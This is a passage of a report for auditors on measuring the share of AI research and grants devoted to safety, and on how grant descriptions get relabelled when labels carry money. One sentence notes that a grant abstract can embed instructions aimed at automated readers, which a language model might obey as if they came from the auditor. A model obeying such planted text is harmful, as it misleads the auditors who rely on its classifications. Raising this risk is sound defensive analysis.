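**University of Wisconsin–Madison.** NSF's 2023 summary describes algorithms that detect data unlike what a system normally receives, to protect systems in unpredictable environments. Li and Zhu presented the project at the workshop in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (2025). In their first example, which fits the summary well, a model trained on driving data is 95% confident that an unfamiliar object is a billboard and that it is safe to keep driving. But one of their three lines of research concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and NSF's summary does not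 mention these. They also cited a 2025 paper that Li co-wrote on how language models that process images handle unfamiliar data.

The project may have moved towards newer systems, or NSF may have left this part out of a one-sentence summary. An auditor should use the full award abstract for the comparison. The slides also don't show that the award paid for the 2025 paper, so an auditor should treat it as a possible output until its acknowledgements confirm the link. Based on the slides, the project belongs under AI safety both before and after the apparent change. The type of system is now closer to those discussed in relation to catastrophic risk, but the failure is still a model misreading unfamiliar data.

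A citation search might miss this project. Its subject is known technically as "distributional shift", a phrase so common in machine learning that Toner and Acharya left it out of their search. None of their three robustness clusters was mainly about distributional shift.

**University of Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta University.** The project description for Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* is about checking that autonomous systems avoid hazards such as collisions with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Papers that match this description would fit the robustness cluster on testing and verification, and would count as AI safety without clear relevance to catastrophic risk.

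Finding all of the project's papers could be difficult because the grant may have a second award number. GrantEngine, a website that republishes grant records, lists nearly the same project text under award number 2612141. The first two digits suggest that NSF assigned this number in fiscal 2026, possibly because a researcher moved to another university and took part of the grant with them. An auditor should check this against NSF's own records and, if it is correct, search for papers under both the old and new numbers. Otherwise the audit will miss the project's later papers, and the work will appear to have stopped.

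**University of Michigan, Arizona State University and Ohio State University.** This team planned to develop safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Arizona State University's award, *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, is for $750,000 from NSF and runs from October 2023 to September 2027. As of October 2026, the award has almost a year left, and some of its papers will probably appear after it ends. An auditor can already check whether the early papers are on the promised subject, but should wait until at least 2028 before concluding that the team failed to deliver something it promised.

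## How large a share of AI research is about safety

An auditor who finds that 3% of a funder's AI awards are about safety will want to compare that with the whole field. Published estimates of safety's share of AI research papers run from about 2% to over 8%. Most of this gap exists because the estimates cover different years, and the share has risen quickly since 2023. The rest exists because the teams defined safety and AI research differently.

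### The Emerging Technology Observatory's count

*Still a drop in the bucket*, the largest count of AI safety research, is by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). It estimates that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The count covers public articles with English titles and abstracts. ETO's coders agreed on 75% of the articles they both read. Annual output of safety articles slightly more than quadrupled over the period, but AI research as a whole was growing too.

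ETO deliberately uses a broad definition, which covers any research on making AI systems work in real conditions with few harmful side effects. The 2% is therefore closer to the share of research on trustworthy AI than to the share on catastrophic risk.

ETO relied on its classifier because there were more than a million AI articles, too many for people to read. It added 15,000 uncoded AI articles to the 2,806 that its staff had coded. The team then developed 83 rules, each of which counts as a vote on whether an article is about safety. Sixty-nine of the rules were based on particular words, venues or publication dates, and 14 were based on groups of articles with similar wording. The staff kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article in a development set.

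The average article received about five votes, and the rules contradicted each other on roughly a tenth of the articles. Software combined the votes into provisional labels, and the team trained a simple statistical model on those labels. In a test on articles that staff had marked by hand, the model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If the hand-marked articles were split in the same proportions as the rest, the test used about 420 of them, and each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

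### Why the test precision does not carry over

Safety articles made up about 31% of the test, partly because ETO drew many of them from safety-related conferences, workshops and online collections. Judging from the published scores, the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the irrelevant articles in the test.

That 13% false-alarm rate can't be right for AI research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, so the model would have produced more than 150,000 false alarms. But it flagged only about 30,000 articles for those years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*.

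A classifier that flags 2% of articles can wrongly flag at most about 2% of the irrelevant ones, because false alarms are part of the flagged total. This false alarm rate is lower than in the test because most AI articles are about subjects such as image recognition or medical prediction, which are easy to reject. The test set probably contained many more near misses.

Even with this cap, precision could have almost any value. The next table applies the base-rate correction from the earlier sections to a flagged share of 2%, with recall fixed at 79.8%.

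| False-alarm rate | Precision | True share of safety articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 2.3% |
| 0.55% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 1.0% | 51% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 0.6% |

The test precision of 73% would hold for the whole literature only if the false-alarm rate were close to 0.55%. People could estimate precision directly, to within about five percentage points, by reading only 300 randomly chosen flagged articles.

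Recall may also be lower than it was in the test, which would make the true share higher. Staff judged the test articles by title and abstract. In the database behind the count, 68% of all articles have an English title but only 41% have an English abstract, so the model may have to judge some AI articles by title alone. If recall were 60% and precision 73%, the true share would be 2.4%.

The growth figures may be exaggerated, because some of the 83 rules used the publication date as a clue. If those rules treated a recent date as a sign of safety research, the provisional labels favoured recent articles, and the model may have learned the same bias.

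### The latest edition and the American share

The current edition covers 2019 to 2024 and gives counts and rounded percentages for each country. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. It lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, or 25% of all AI articles, which implies about 1.85 million worldwide. Safety's share of AI research is therefore about 3%. The AI total is consistent with ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, in which nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research.

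The rise from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks. The first edition counted 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million, which is 2.5%, but ETO reported the share as 2%. The six-year average also doesn't show that safety's share nearly doubled from 2017 to 2022, as safety articles grew 315% and all AI articles grew 121%. If both had grown at steady rates, the share would have risen from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022.

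The proportion of safety articles with an American author has roughly halved across the three editions.

| Years covered | Safety articles | US share | US safety articles | US share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 18% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | – |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 14% |

Changes in the data explain at least part of the latest drop. The American count fell by about 1,700 when the period moved forward a year, dropping 2018 and adding 2024. But ETO reports that American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, so the newer period should contain more American articles. In October 2025 ETO updated its data sources and the software that matches authors to institutions. An article the software cannot match still counts towards the world total but not towards any country.

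If the American count had merely stayed at 13,500, the US share would have been 24%. So if the world totals are comparable, revised data accounts for at least three of the nine percentage points the US share lost between the last two editions.

Over all three editions, the American share of all AI articles fell from 18% to 14%. The same proportional fall would have taken the American share of safety articles from 40% to 31%, about half of the actual drop. That half matches the decline across AI research, whether real or due to revised data. The other ten points are specific to safety. One likely cause is faster growth elsewhere, since safety output rose 365% in China and about sixteenfold in India, from a very small base.

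This does not mean that American researchers have turned away from safety. Semafor reported from the first edition that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. In the latest counts, the American share is 4.5% and the Chinese share is 1.5%.

### The leading conferences

The researchers who traced the funding of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS identified those papers using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model. It classified all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, separating safety research on advanced AI from work on fairness, general reliability and explanations of ordinary models. This definition of safety research is much narrower than ETO's.

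| Conference year | Safety's share | Safety papers, out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The 2026 figure is provisional because NeurIPS takes place late in the year. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025 and 6% of them are about safety, the share for the whole year will be about 7.6%.

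The researchers describe a 25-fold rise in the share since 2019, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine safety papers. Five papers would have made the rise 45-fold, and 13 would have made it 17-fold. The fourfold rise from 2023 to 2025 is better established.

They published the model's reasoning for every paper but no precision or recall figures. The low share in the early years limits how many papers the model can have wrongly flagged. In 2019 it flagged nine papers out of 2,701, so at most 0.3% of that year's papers were wrongly flagged. The later figures are less certain, because conferences now accept many papers on making language models more truthful or reliable, which are easily mistaken for safety research. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the irrelevant papers in 2026, about 220 of the 999 papers it flagged would be mistakes.

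Silva and Oduro (2026) got nearly the same result in *Whose Safety?*, which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share was 3.1% for 2020 to 2025 as a whole, compared with 3.2% at the three conferences in the first count. It rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. However, about 59% of the papers in the second count come from the same three conferences, and both teams separated safety from ethics and reliability in much the same way. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on one team's prompt, but it can't show that the shared definition is right.

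Silva and Oduro argue that a field that treats misuse and loss of control as catastrophes, but racism as mere bias, has decided whose harm counts. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, eight mention race. The total also depends heavily on whether ethics papers count as safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a set of 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, sorted by their keywords. About 45% were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics and 9% mixed. Counting all of them as safety would give more than twice as many safety papers as counting only those purely about safety.

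### What the conference papers are about

The label "safety" is broad, and some topics under it get much more work than others. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 are about interpretability, 457 about training systems to follow human intentions, 298 about robustness to hostile inputs and 286 about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These four topics make up 73% of the total.

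Of the safety papers, 164 are about overseeing systems that people cannot easily check, 55 are about tests for dangerous capabilities, and 34 are about scheming and deception. Nine are about control, which means limiting the damage a system could do even if it were working against its operators. Five are about models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them, and three are about biological risk. Together these six topics account for 270 papers, or 12% of the safety papers and 0.5% of all the papers the conferences accepted.

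That 0.5% is a rough guide to how much of the research is directly about catastrophic risk. Interpretability could help people detect a deceptive system, so some of the 657 papers may also belong in the total. The language model also gave each paper only one topic, and it may have chosen "dangerous capabilities" for a test of whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen. The researchers note that much safety work appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, which they did not count.

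### Papers from AI companies

Estimates for companies tend to be higher, largely because of the denominator. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative-AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content. Of 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178, or 12%, were about safety and reliability. In a breakdown of fewer papers, the share was 20% for companies (255 of 1,272) and 14% for universities (438 of 3,140). The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and pre-release testing, with little on problems that arise once a system is in use.

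ETO's counts, which cover all of a company's AI articles, give lower shares. Based on those counts, safety articles made up 7% of Microsoft's AI articles from 2019 to 2024, 9% of IBM's and 3% of Alibaba's.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classifies research by title alone. Finke collected 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list, then used Google's Gemini Flash 3 to estimate the probability that each title was about safety. Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over time, OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly.

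The trend for Anthropic is doubtful. A reader pointed out that the company publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched. Another reader objected that AI companies often publish safety research but rarely publish the work that improves their best models, so the published share would overstate how much of their effort goes to safety. DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how much of its language model work is about safety. Finke acknowledged that the analysis also gives a short post and a long research project equal weight.

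*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. This category is more relevant to catastrophic risk than "safety and reliability", but calculating a reliable share would also require data on the companies' unpublished work.

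### Where "1 to 3%" comes from

Another widely repeated figure is that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. It comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024. The paper cites two earlier works for the estimate and includes no count of its own.

One of the two may be Toner and Acharya's study of research clusters, since Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* article. Their eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, about 1.3% of the 1.2 million AI articles that ETO counted for 2017 to 2022. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different years. ETO's 2% falls in the middle of the range.

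*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a similar figure, about 2% of papers at the top machine learning conferences, also taken from an earlier work. In the later count of those conferences, the share was 1.0% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023. So "1 to 3%" was a fair summary when Bengio and colleagues wrote it, but it has been out of date for the leading conferences since 2024.

### Comparing like with like

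| Estimate | Years | Definition and method | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, second edition | 2018–2023 | Broad; trained classifier | All AI articles in English | about 2% |
| ETO, current edition | 2019–2024 | Broad; trained classifier | About 1.85 million AI articles in English | about 3% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2024 | Narrow; language model | 31,566 accepted papers | 1.9% |
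| Three conferences, without NeurIPS | 2026 | Narrow; language model | 11,979 accepted papers | 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2025 | Narrow; language model | 20,160 papers at ten conferences | 6.4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 2020 to March 2025 | Broad; safety and reliability topics | 9,439 generative-AI papers | 12% |

The narrow definition's 8.3% is higher than the 2% from ETO's broad definition because it describes a single recent year. In the second and third rows of figures, which cover 2019 to 2024, the broad definition gives the larger share, as one would expect, at about 3% compared with 1.9% for the narrow one.

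The estimates also use different denominators. ETO's includes hundreds of thousands of articles that apply AI in medicine, robotics and other fields, where few people study the safety of AI itself. Strauss and colleagues counted only generative AI research, where much of the recent safety work is concentrated. Under ETO's broad definition of safety, the share of the 2026 conference papers would probably be well above 8.3%, because that definition includes robustness, fairness and explanation.

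An auditor should therefore compare a funder's safety share with an estimate that uses a similar definition, period and denominator. For a university programme in core machine learning, the conference figures for the same years are the closest match. For a science agency that also funds AI in hospitals and on farms, ETO's figure is a closer match.

### Does a small share mean too little money?

Bengio and colleagues mentioned the 1–3% figure when arguing that safety research is lagging behind. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. But safety's share of papers is a poor guide to its share of money. The Federation of American Scientists found that trustworthy AI received 10–15% of the AI money in its NSF sample in most years, several times the share of articles that ETO found, although both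 definitions were broad. Part of that gap may be peculiar to NSF, but papers also vary enormously in cost. If 8% of papers are about safety, they receive less than 1% of the money if each of the others costs ten times as much, but about 21% if safety papers cost three times as much as the others.

Safety research can also be measured by counting the people who do it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number working on technical AI safety at 620 full-time equivalents in 2025, based on a list of safety organisations. The three leading conferences accepted 744 safety papers that year, but most safety papers have no detected link to dedicated safety organisations. A headcount of those organisations therefore leaves out much of the university research.

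Even an accurate figure for safety's share of funding would not show whether safety gets too little, because the share falls whenever other AI research grows faster. If the number of articles on AI in medicine doubled, safety's share would drop even if no safety researcher lost a job and AI systems became no more dangerous. Semafor suggested that 30,000 safety papers was a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T. It also noted that companies would say safety is part of their ordinary development work and doesn't always appear as a separate paper.

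The comparison with cars is weak if AI could cause irreversible harm, because car makers had decades to learn from accidents. Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared for advanced AI would be far worse than preparing too early, and that the open problems need dedicated research and won't disappear as systems become more capable. This is a better argument for more funding than the percentage is, because it would hold at 2% or at 20%. A large share could still be inadequate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that the proportion of researchers working on safety doesn't determine how safe AI is, and that technical research is only part of what is needed.

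Specific gaps are more persuasive than the overall share. Leading conferences published nine papers on control in eight years, which is very few for a problem that governments list among the main risks of AI, even allowing for work published elsewhere. To show that money is the obstacle, someone would also have to find good projects that went unfunded. A funder could look for these among its rejected proposals, but outside auditors usually can't, because NSF's public database lists only awards.

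## How descriptions change when a label matters

A search or classifier that passes its test on old awards can fail on new ones if a label has since started to cost or earn money. People then have a reason to relabel projects, which means changing the description to gain or avoid a label without changing the work. Applicants can do this by rewriting an abstract, and agencies by moving existing projects into a category they have promised to expand. Auditors can also distort the total without changing any descriptions, by picking a definition that produces the number they want.

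### Applicants and flagged words

In 2003 congressional staff sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, most of them on sexual behaviour or drug use, that conservative critics considered a waste of money. NIH reviewed every grant and cancelled none. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner surveyed the researchers involved, and 82 of 162 replied. About half (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of new applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." Researchers said that NIH staff often recommended removing such words.

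About 24% went further than changing the wording, with 7% reframing their studies and 17% dropping or not renewing them. These are self-reports from half the group, so the exact shares are uncertain, but rewording was about twice as common as changing the research.

The pressure in 2025 was stronger, because agencies were cancelling grants. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) quotes NIH guidance from March 2025 that came out in a lawsuit. Under this guidance, staff were to look for DEI content before releasing money. If an award did not support DEI activities but contained related language, they were to request a new version with "the DEI language removed". In these cases, NIH itself was asking for new descriptions of projects it intended to keep funding.

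*GrantCheck*, by Shi, Oztekin and colleagues, describes a program that the University of Massachusetts Chan Medical School built to help its researchers find flagged terms before they applied for grants. The program searches a draft for 238 terms, most of them from the Senate committee's list of DEI words, and copies the sentence containing each match. A language model proposes a substitute, and the program checks the substitute for flagged terms before showing it to the researcher. Test users liked "broad representation" for "diversity" and "fair access" for "equity", but not "midwifery health" for "women's health".

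In a test on five documents containing 22 flagged terms, GrantCheck handled 16 correctly and raised no false alarms, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 73%. With so few terms, the 95% interval for recall runs from 56% to 87%. Most of the misses occurred because the language model received too many sentences at once and skipped some. The initial search still listed those terms, so a determined applicant could remove more than 73% of the flagged terms. The medical school received 128 requests for access in the first month, but this doesn't measure how many researchers adopted the suggestions.

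An auditor who searches for the Senate committee's terms will miss an application that was reworded with GrantCheck's help, though a human reader would still understand "fair access". The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026) reports that several agencies have disclosed their search terms in court, which also makes flagged words easier to avoid.

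DEI terms have become much less common in NSF abstracts since the screening began. DeepAudit, a nonprofit that does research with AI tools, found them in 34% of NSF awards in 2022 and 9% in 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*. Awards that contained at least one of seven common terms were worth $3.4 billion in 2021 and $400 million in 2025. These dollar figures count an award's full value even if the term appears only in a sentence about outreach.

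The Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, presented the fall as a success for the Trump administration. DeepAudit's own director of technology, Leif Rasmussen, was less sure. He said applicants might have changed or removed the terms while pursuing the same research, and that DeepAudit planned to follow some of the scientists to find out.

### How much was only rewording

A term can become rarer because researchers describe the same projects differently, because they propose different projects, or because the funder selects different ones. Comparing two versions of the same grant removes the effect of selection. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* summarises a study that made this comparison for 1,967 NIH grants. In 2025, words on a list of diversity terms disappeared from the abstracts at ten times the rate of control words.

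The same study found a drop across 17,701 new grants, from 11.1 diversity words per 1,000 in October 2024 to 5.4 in November. This was before the new administration took office, and applicants would have written most of those proposals months earlier. Later edits may explain part of the drop. Xie and colleagues found that, among awards NIH issued before January 20, 2025, 23% of summaries containing screened terms had changed, compared with 0.8% of other summaries. NIH's public record doesn't keep the earlier text or the date of an edit, so a grant dated November 2024 may carry wording from the following spring.

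Xie and colleagues followed 37,790 continuing NIH awards from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025. Among the 5,461 awards that had an abstract in both years and a screened term in the 2024 summary, 40% had no screened term in the 2025 summary. The comparable figure a year earlier was below 0.1%. Harmless phrases such as "a minority of cells" nearly always survived, so whoever edited the summaries paid attention to meaning.

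These edits also changed NIH's statistics. The agency uses software to sort awards into more than 300 spending categories based on their text. One category covers research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Of 778 continuing projects in this category whose summaries stayed the same, 99.4% kept the label. Of 281 continuing projects whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, only 15.7% kept it.

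To see whether the research had changed too, reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects whose new summaries no longer named the population. They judged that 20 had changed only in wording, while 49 had altered an aim, an outcome or another part of the planned research. One had a completely new summary. The reviewers often disagreed (kappa = 0.47) before a third person settled the disputes, so the split between 20 and 49 is approximate.

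Even a rewritten aim doesn't prove that the laboratory or clinic did anything different, so Xie and colleagues also checked clinical trial registrations, which the 2025 review did not govern. Among trials whose eligibility rules had named the population, the rules stopped naming it in 7 of the 45 whose grant summary also stopped naming it (16%), compared with 5 of the 105 whose summary was unchanged (5%). These numbers are small, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Most of these trials were still registered as recruiting from the same population, though researchers can be slow to update a registration.

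Published spending on minority health fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in one year. In the set of awards that Xie and colleagues could follow, it fell by $554 million. Continuing projects that lost the minority health label after their descriptions stopped naming the population had accounted for $125 million in fiscal 2024, a little over a fifth of that fall. The effect of rewording could be smaller, since the research itself may have changed in some of these projects. It could also be larger, because researchers can reword a new proposal before anyone outside sees it, which leaves no earlier version to compare.

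Better evidence of a change in subject comes from economics, where researchers usually post working papers long before publication. For *Science under Threat* (2026), Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer collected 28,081 papers from 2020 to mid-2026 and used a language model to find those that applied a flagged word to gender, race or the environment. About 11% did. After 2024, the share fell by 2.5 percentage points at American universities that depend heavily on federal research money, relative to those that depend on it less.

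About half of this decline came from papers whose main question was about one of those topics, which suggests that some economists moved to other subjects. The estimate is borderline significant (*p* = 0.052). It shrinks by about half and is no longer significant when the comparison follows individual authors and classifies them by their own university.

To tell whether NSF-funded research had changed or had only been reworded, an auditor would need the original proposal, every later version of the abstract, and the date and author of each edit. The auditor would also need records from outside the grant file, such as code and experimental protocols, to see what the team did. Rejected proposals would show whether applicants had stopped proposing a kind of work or reviewers had stopped choosing it. NSF should have most of the grant records, but the public can see only the current abstract of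 each funded award.

### Agencies that report totals

When a government promises to spend more on something, its agencies have an incentive to count generously. Climate aid is the best-studied example. Donor governments use the OECD's "Rio markers" to label their own aid projects by whether climate is a principal objective, a significant one or not an objective. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that the share of bilateral aid marked principal or significant has risen from 7% to 27% since 2009. It also cites a study that found projects "relabelled" as climate finance halfway through.

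*Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2011) checked the labels that 21 donors gave their projects from 1995 to 2007, using keyword searches of project descriptions and hand-coding. Around a third of the projects marked as reducing greenhouse gas emissions had nothing to do with climate. The label's precision, meaning the share of marked projects that qualified as emission-reduction projects, was a little over 25%, compared with 82% for the nanotechnology lists that GAO audited. Questionable entries in the database included a festival of love films in Belgium, uniforms for park guards in Central America and a study of elephant calls.

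Later studies, including one by Weikmans and colleagues in 2017, also judged the markers unreliable. Germanwatch, a German environmental group, recoded aid marked as helping countries adapt to climate change and found similar problems. It suggested causes including rushed coding, vague OECD definitions and political motives, so an inflated total doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Michaelowa and Michaelowa suspected political motives because climate policy is popular, so agencies gain from making their work look relevant to it.

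The European Union counts 0%, 40% or 100% of each spending item as climate spending. Using this method, the European Commission reported €216 billion of climate spending in the 2014–2020 budget, about 20% of the total. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the figure was at least €72 billion too high and that the real share was probably around 13%. Most of the excess came from agriculture.

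The 40% weight is convenient because nobody has to measure how much each programme contributes. A €10 billion farm programme adds €4 billion to the climate total whether or not farmers cut their emissions. An agency that counted every "partly relevant" AI grant at half its value would have the same problem unless someone had checked that half was about right on average.

### Auditors who want a finding

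Outside auditors can have incentives too. The Senate committee's staff set out to find DEI grants, and a loose definition helped them report thousands. Carr and Manto's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage* reports that Darren Lipomi, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, found his project on the list. He said it aimed to help throat cancer patients recover faster from radiation therapy. The House Science Committee Democrats who attacked the list also had a political interest in showing that it was wrong.

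A group campaigning for more AI safety funding benefits from reporting that a small share of awards is relevant to catastrophic risk, while an agency under criticism benefits from reporting a large share. Either can report the share it prefers without misdescribing any award, as the invented portfolio of ten awards showed. Readers need the list of coded awards and the rules used to code them, so that someone with a different interest can repeat the count.

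### Proposals written with language models

Rewriting a proposal used to take time and some knowledge of the field whose terms the applicant wanted to use. Shi and colleagues estimate that GrantCheck costs about four cents for a document full of flagged terms. They also plan to add a component that would check how well a proposal fits the funder's priorities and suggest which sections to emphasise. That could help applicants gain a label as well as avoid one.

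Qian and colleagues examined about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities, including rejected ones, and 131,000 public awards from NSF and NIH. To detect AI-assisted writing, they compared each text's vocabulary with that of 2021 abstracts and GPT-3.5 rewrites of them. From 2023 the abstracts split into two groups, one with almost no sign of language model use and another in which a model had apparently altered around 10–15% of the sentences.

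They then compared each abstract with everything the same agency had funded in the previous year and ranked the abstracts from 0 (least distinctive) to 100 (most distinctive). When the same researcher went from light to heavy use of a language model, the abstracts of their NSF awards fell about five points and those of their NIH awards about four. At NIH, heavier use also went with a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding, while NSF showed no significant link. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian said the team could only speculate about the reason for the NIH result.

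This is weaker evidence of relabelling than it seems. Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 2021 abstracts, and this hardly changed how distinctive they were. That suggests the newer proposals contain more conventional ideas, not just more conventional phrasing. Researchers may also rely on language models more when they propose something conventional. But Qian and colleagues did not ask the model to make an abstract fit a particular priority, as an applicant seeking a label would.

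If two different projects have the same abstract, a classifier that reads only abstracts must give them the same label, however capable it is. Language models make such overlaps more likely, because an applicant with no background in AI safety can now produce a convincing paragraph about it in seconds. A description can also contain instructions aimed at automated readers, and a language model might follow them as if they came from the auditor.

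The statistical corrections in the earlier sections do not correct for relabelling if the auditor measured the error rates before it began. Suppose 5% of awards are relevant and a classifier has 80% recall and 98% specificity. Suppose also that one in 20 of the irrelevant awards later adds safety language that the classifier accepts.

| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| True share of relevant awards | 5% | 5% |
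| Flagged share | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Precision | 68% | 38% |
| Estimate corrected with the old error rates | 5% | 11% |

The auditor would report that the relevant share had more than doubled. Coding a new sample by hand would help if applicants had added only a closing sentence, which a person can discount. It would help much less if they had rewritten the whole abstract, because the coders would be reading the same text as the classifier.

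Auditors also can't simply set aside abstracts that look machine-written. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often 68 words and phrases typical of language models appeared in 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and Britain's main research funder, UKRI. Their frequency rose by between 27% and 54% after the release of ChatGPT. In 2026 it fell well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but was still rising at NIH. Naser warns that such counts depend on which models people use and on whether writers know the telltale words, so a fall doesn't show that researchers have stopped using the models.

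### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

None of these studies measured relabelling in AI safety grants, so they are analogies. The DEI case differs because researchers in 2025 removed words that could lose them a grant, whereas an applicant seeking safety money would usually have to add claims. Expert reviewers can challenge those claims, particularly where the funder requires a safety plan, as NSF's safety programme did. Relabelling is probably easier in ordinary AI programmes, where a promise of "safe and trustworthy" systems may be one sentence that no reviewer scores.

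The climate comparison is also imperfect because donors report their totals to show progress on international commitments, whereas NSF's AI budget table has no line for safety. NSF therefore has little reason to inflate a safety total now, although a spending target from Congress could quickly give it a reason.

In other respects, relabelling may be easier in AI safety than in these cases. Xie and colleagues could compare grant summaries with a public register of clinical trials, but AI research has no equivalent register. Researchers can also describe many AI projects accurately in more than one way. A team that studies the inner workings of language models can present its work as a way to detect deception or to improve accuracy, and may choose whichever the funder prefers that year.

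## Defining categories that are hard to game

A criterion is hard to game when meeting it takes about as much effort as doing the research. An applicant can add "safe and trustworthy" to an abstract in seconds, so an auditor can learn little from a category based on those words once applicants can get money by using them. If the category instead requires months of safety experiments, an applicant would save little effort by gaming it.

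*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) mathematically models a person who divides limited effort among several activities, while an evaluator scores only the visible results. In one example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers, and the teacher sees only the marks. Unless the student could get better marks by putting the same effort into cheating and copying, the teacher can find a grading rule that rewards studying. If any reasonable rule works, a weighted sum of the marks works too.

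The same reasoning applies to grants. Suppose a funder sees a project's abstract and, later, its papers. Safety research improves both, but a researcher could also reword the abstract or make unrelated papers look like safety research. Let an hour of real research improve the abstract *a* times as much as an hour of rewording, and improve the papers *c* times as much as an hour of dressing them up. The funder can make research the best choice only if

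*a* + *c* ≥ 1

If *a* + *c* is below 1, the researcher can replace each hour of research with *a* hours of rewording and *c* hours of dressing up, look just as good and have time left over. If *a* + *c* is at least 1, the funder can set the weights so that an hour of either kind of faking earns one point. An hour of research then earns *a* + *c* points, which is at least as many.

If one hour of rewording helps the abstract as much as 100 hours of research, then *a*, the ratio of faking time to research time, is 0.01, and the papers have to be almost as hard to fake as to produce honestly. Adding a second text check that is just as easy to fake barely helps. But if two checks each take half as long to fake as to meet honestly, faking both takes just as long as doing the research, because the same research satisfies both while a faker has to work on each separately.

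In the model, applicants care only about their score. Most researchers also care what they study, so some will do the promised work even when faking it would be easier. Researchers who already have another project in mind are the most tempted to relabel it.

Raising the cut-off, for example by requiring three safety terms instead of two, would do little to prevent gaming. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the cut-off choose manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail, over improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work. Moving the cut-off changes who is close to it, but whether people manipulate or improve depends on how much effort each option takes and how well it works.

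### Four kinds of definition

An auditor can define a category by vocabulary, by research topic, by stated purpose, or by how a project's results would reduce risk.

| Definition | Cheapest way to gain the label | Relevant work it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: the abstract contains "AI safety" | Add the words | Projects described in technical terms |
| Topic: the project is about interpretability | Choose an interpretability project that mainly improves performance | Projects on topics missing from the list |
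| Purpose: the team says it wants to make AI safe | Add a sentence about motivation | Projects whose teams give another motive |
| Route: the team explains what harm its results would reduce, and how | Invent a plausible route and promise experiments | Basic research with no clear route yet |

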